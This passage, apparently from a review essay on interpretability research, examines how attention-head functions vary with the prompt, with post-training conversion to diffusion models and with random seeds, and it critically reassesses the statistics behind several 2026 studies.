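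*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that when different tasks share a head, the head's output often differs between them. It also finds that 73% of the important heads for a single task are the same whether the prompt gives an instruction or a series of examples, and that these heads produce the same output for both kinds of prompt.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) shows how what a head does can change without any training. The prompts state whether there is a link from A to B, B to C and A to C, then ask about one of the links. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's early activity could make it answer about the second link, although the written instruction still asked about the first. The same later heads then responded to a different fact.

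The heads' effect on one another also changed between tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett measured how a later head reacted to small changes in an earlier one, and used these measurements to predict how the later head would react to a new change. For Google's Gemma model, predictions based on the current task had 54% less error than predictions that averaged over both tasks. For Alibaba's Qwen model, the improvement was only 5%, so this effect is well supported only in Gemma.

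A head's function depends on the prompt as well as on its weights. If a head scores differently on a test at two checkpoints, its weights may have changed, or the model may now process the test as a different task.

### What later training keeps

Companies often train a finished model further for a new purpose, and its old circuits may or may not survive. An extreme case is converting an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right, into a masked diffusion model, which starts with blanks and can fill them in any order. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two converted models with their originals.

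For each model and task, they found the 1,000 connections between components that contributed most to the answer. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the old and new connections, and the average layer in which the important components lie, before and after conversion:

| Task | Qwen to Dream: overlap | Average layer | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: overlap | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which name comes next | 0.19 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.09 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
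| A later year | 0.29 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.05 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 0.01 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.03 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 0.23 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.02 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

A model can do the first two tasks using only the earlier text, while the last two require the whole sequence. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the old pathways for the first kind of task and reorganises them for the second.

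The change in depth supports this better than the overlap does. For the last two tasks, the important components moved down by about 9 to 12 layers in both pairs of models. But in the Qwen pair, the overlap was higher for filling a gap than for names, which should have been better preserved. Even the highest overlap, 0.29, means that 55% of the important connections were replaced.

The overlap expected by chance is almost zero, so some of the old structure survived. It is unclear how much of the change is due to diffusion, because conversion also involved new data and a long period of further training. Continuing to train the original models in the ordinary way for as long would provide a baseline. The comparison also includes only problems that both models solved, so it doesn't measure abilities that the conversion added or destroyed.

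### What data and architecture can determine

Nobody can predict from the data and the architecture alone which head in a layer will end up with a given function. All the heads in a layer have the same design, and their starting weights come from the same random distribution. If two heads swapped all their starting weights, the result would be an equally likely start, and the same training would produce the same network with the two heads swapped. Every head in the layer therefore has the same chance of ending up with the function until the starting weights are known. The same is true of neurons in a layer.

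The data and architecture can still determine which functions develop, when they develop and in which layers. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula for the timing of induction heads. They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes B (the number of texts in each training step) and context sizes C (the number of tokens in each text). Induction heads began to form after about

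tokens = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

When the batch size doubles, they form after fewer steps but about 55% more tokens, because each step uses twice as many tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 0.8 billion tokens. This is consistent with Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B, which showed no clear induction head at 0.5 billion tokens and a strong one by 2.1 billion.

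The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, but this is partly automatic because both counts include the batch size B and context size C as factors. Predicting the number of steps is a more demanding test of the formula. Results for six combinations of batch and context size varied little across three random seeds, which suggests that chance has little effect on the timing.

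Whether induction heads form depends on repetition in the training data. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token reappears in their training texts and how often the same token follows it as before. When 10% of tokens were reappearances, induction heads formed if the next token matched at least 30% of the time, but not if it matched 10% or 20% of the time. When it matched only 10% of the time, the heads didn't form however common reappearances were.

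None of this evidence identifies a particular head. Aoyama and colleagues track the highest induction score of any head in the model, so their curve would look the same if one head took over from another.

The order in which models acquire skills also seems to depend little on chance. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, naming a capital city or translating a word and then reversing its letters. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when it first reached a fixed accuracy, such as 80%. The average rank correlation between models was 0.81, even though the models had different designs and training data. Models mostly learned combined tasks after the simpler tasks they were made of.

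This agreement disappeared when Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model reached a given share of its own best accuracy. Under a fixed threshold, hard tasks come late for every model, and tasks that a model never learned were all counted as last. The agreement under the fixed threshold therefore shows that the same tasks are hard for different models, but it is weaker evidence that the models go through the same stages in the same order.

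### What changes with the seed

Duan and colleagues trained GPT-2 with different random seeds and found that grammatical specialisation developed in nearly the same layers each time, with a correlation of 0.98 between runs. The correlation between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.66. This difference can't be attributed to architecture alone, because Pythia was also trained on different data.

The specialised neurons, by contrast, had an overlap of only 1.5% between two seeds, which is no higher than chance. About 467 of the 9,216 neurons counted as specialised in each model, so two random selections would have about 5% of their neurons in common, or a Jaccard overlap of 2.6%. Duan and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that the models reach similar abilities through different internal circuits. But by the swapping argument, the overlap would be at chance level even if both models had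 learned exactly the same circuit, because the matching neurons would have different numbers. To find out whether the circuits differ, researchers would have to match neurons by what they do.

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) report the opposite. They trained a small transformer, with 16 attention heads in four layers, to recognise sprays of particles from top quarks in simulated collisions. They repeated the training with five seeds and removed each head in turn. The same six heads were the most important every time, and only their order varied. They see this as evidence that the task and the data, rather than the random start, determine the circuit.

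If the starting weights were independent, the five runs would be very unlikely to agree on which heads are important. Even if the data and architecture fixed the number of important heads in each layer at two, three, none and one, there would still be 96 ways to choose them, and the chance that four more runs would all match the first would be about one in 85 million. The variation between seeds was also suspiciously uniform, with a standard deviation between 0.050 and 0.056 for every head, whether removing the head did great harm or none.

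The five networks weren't identical, since their accuracy differed slightly. The seeds may have changed the order of the training examples but not the starting weights. If so, the result would still mean that the starting weights determined which heads would matter, whatever the order of the data. Comparing the networks' starting weights would settle whether they were the same.

Other sets of six heads can also do the task. With all other heads switched off, the original six kept 97% of the network's score. Rai and Ganguly tried 200 random sets of six heads, and eight did at least as well.
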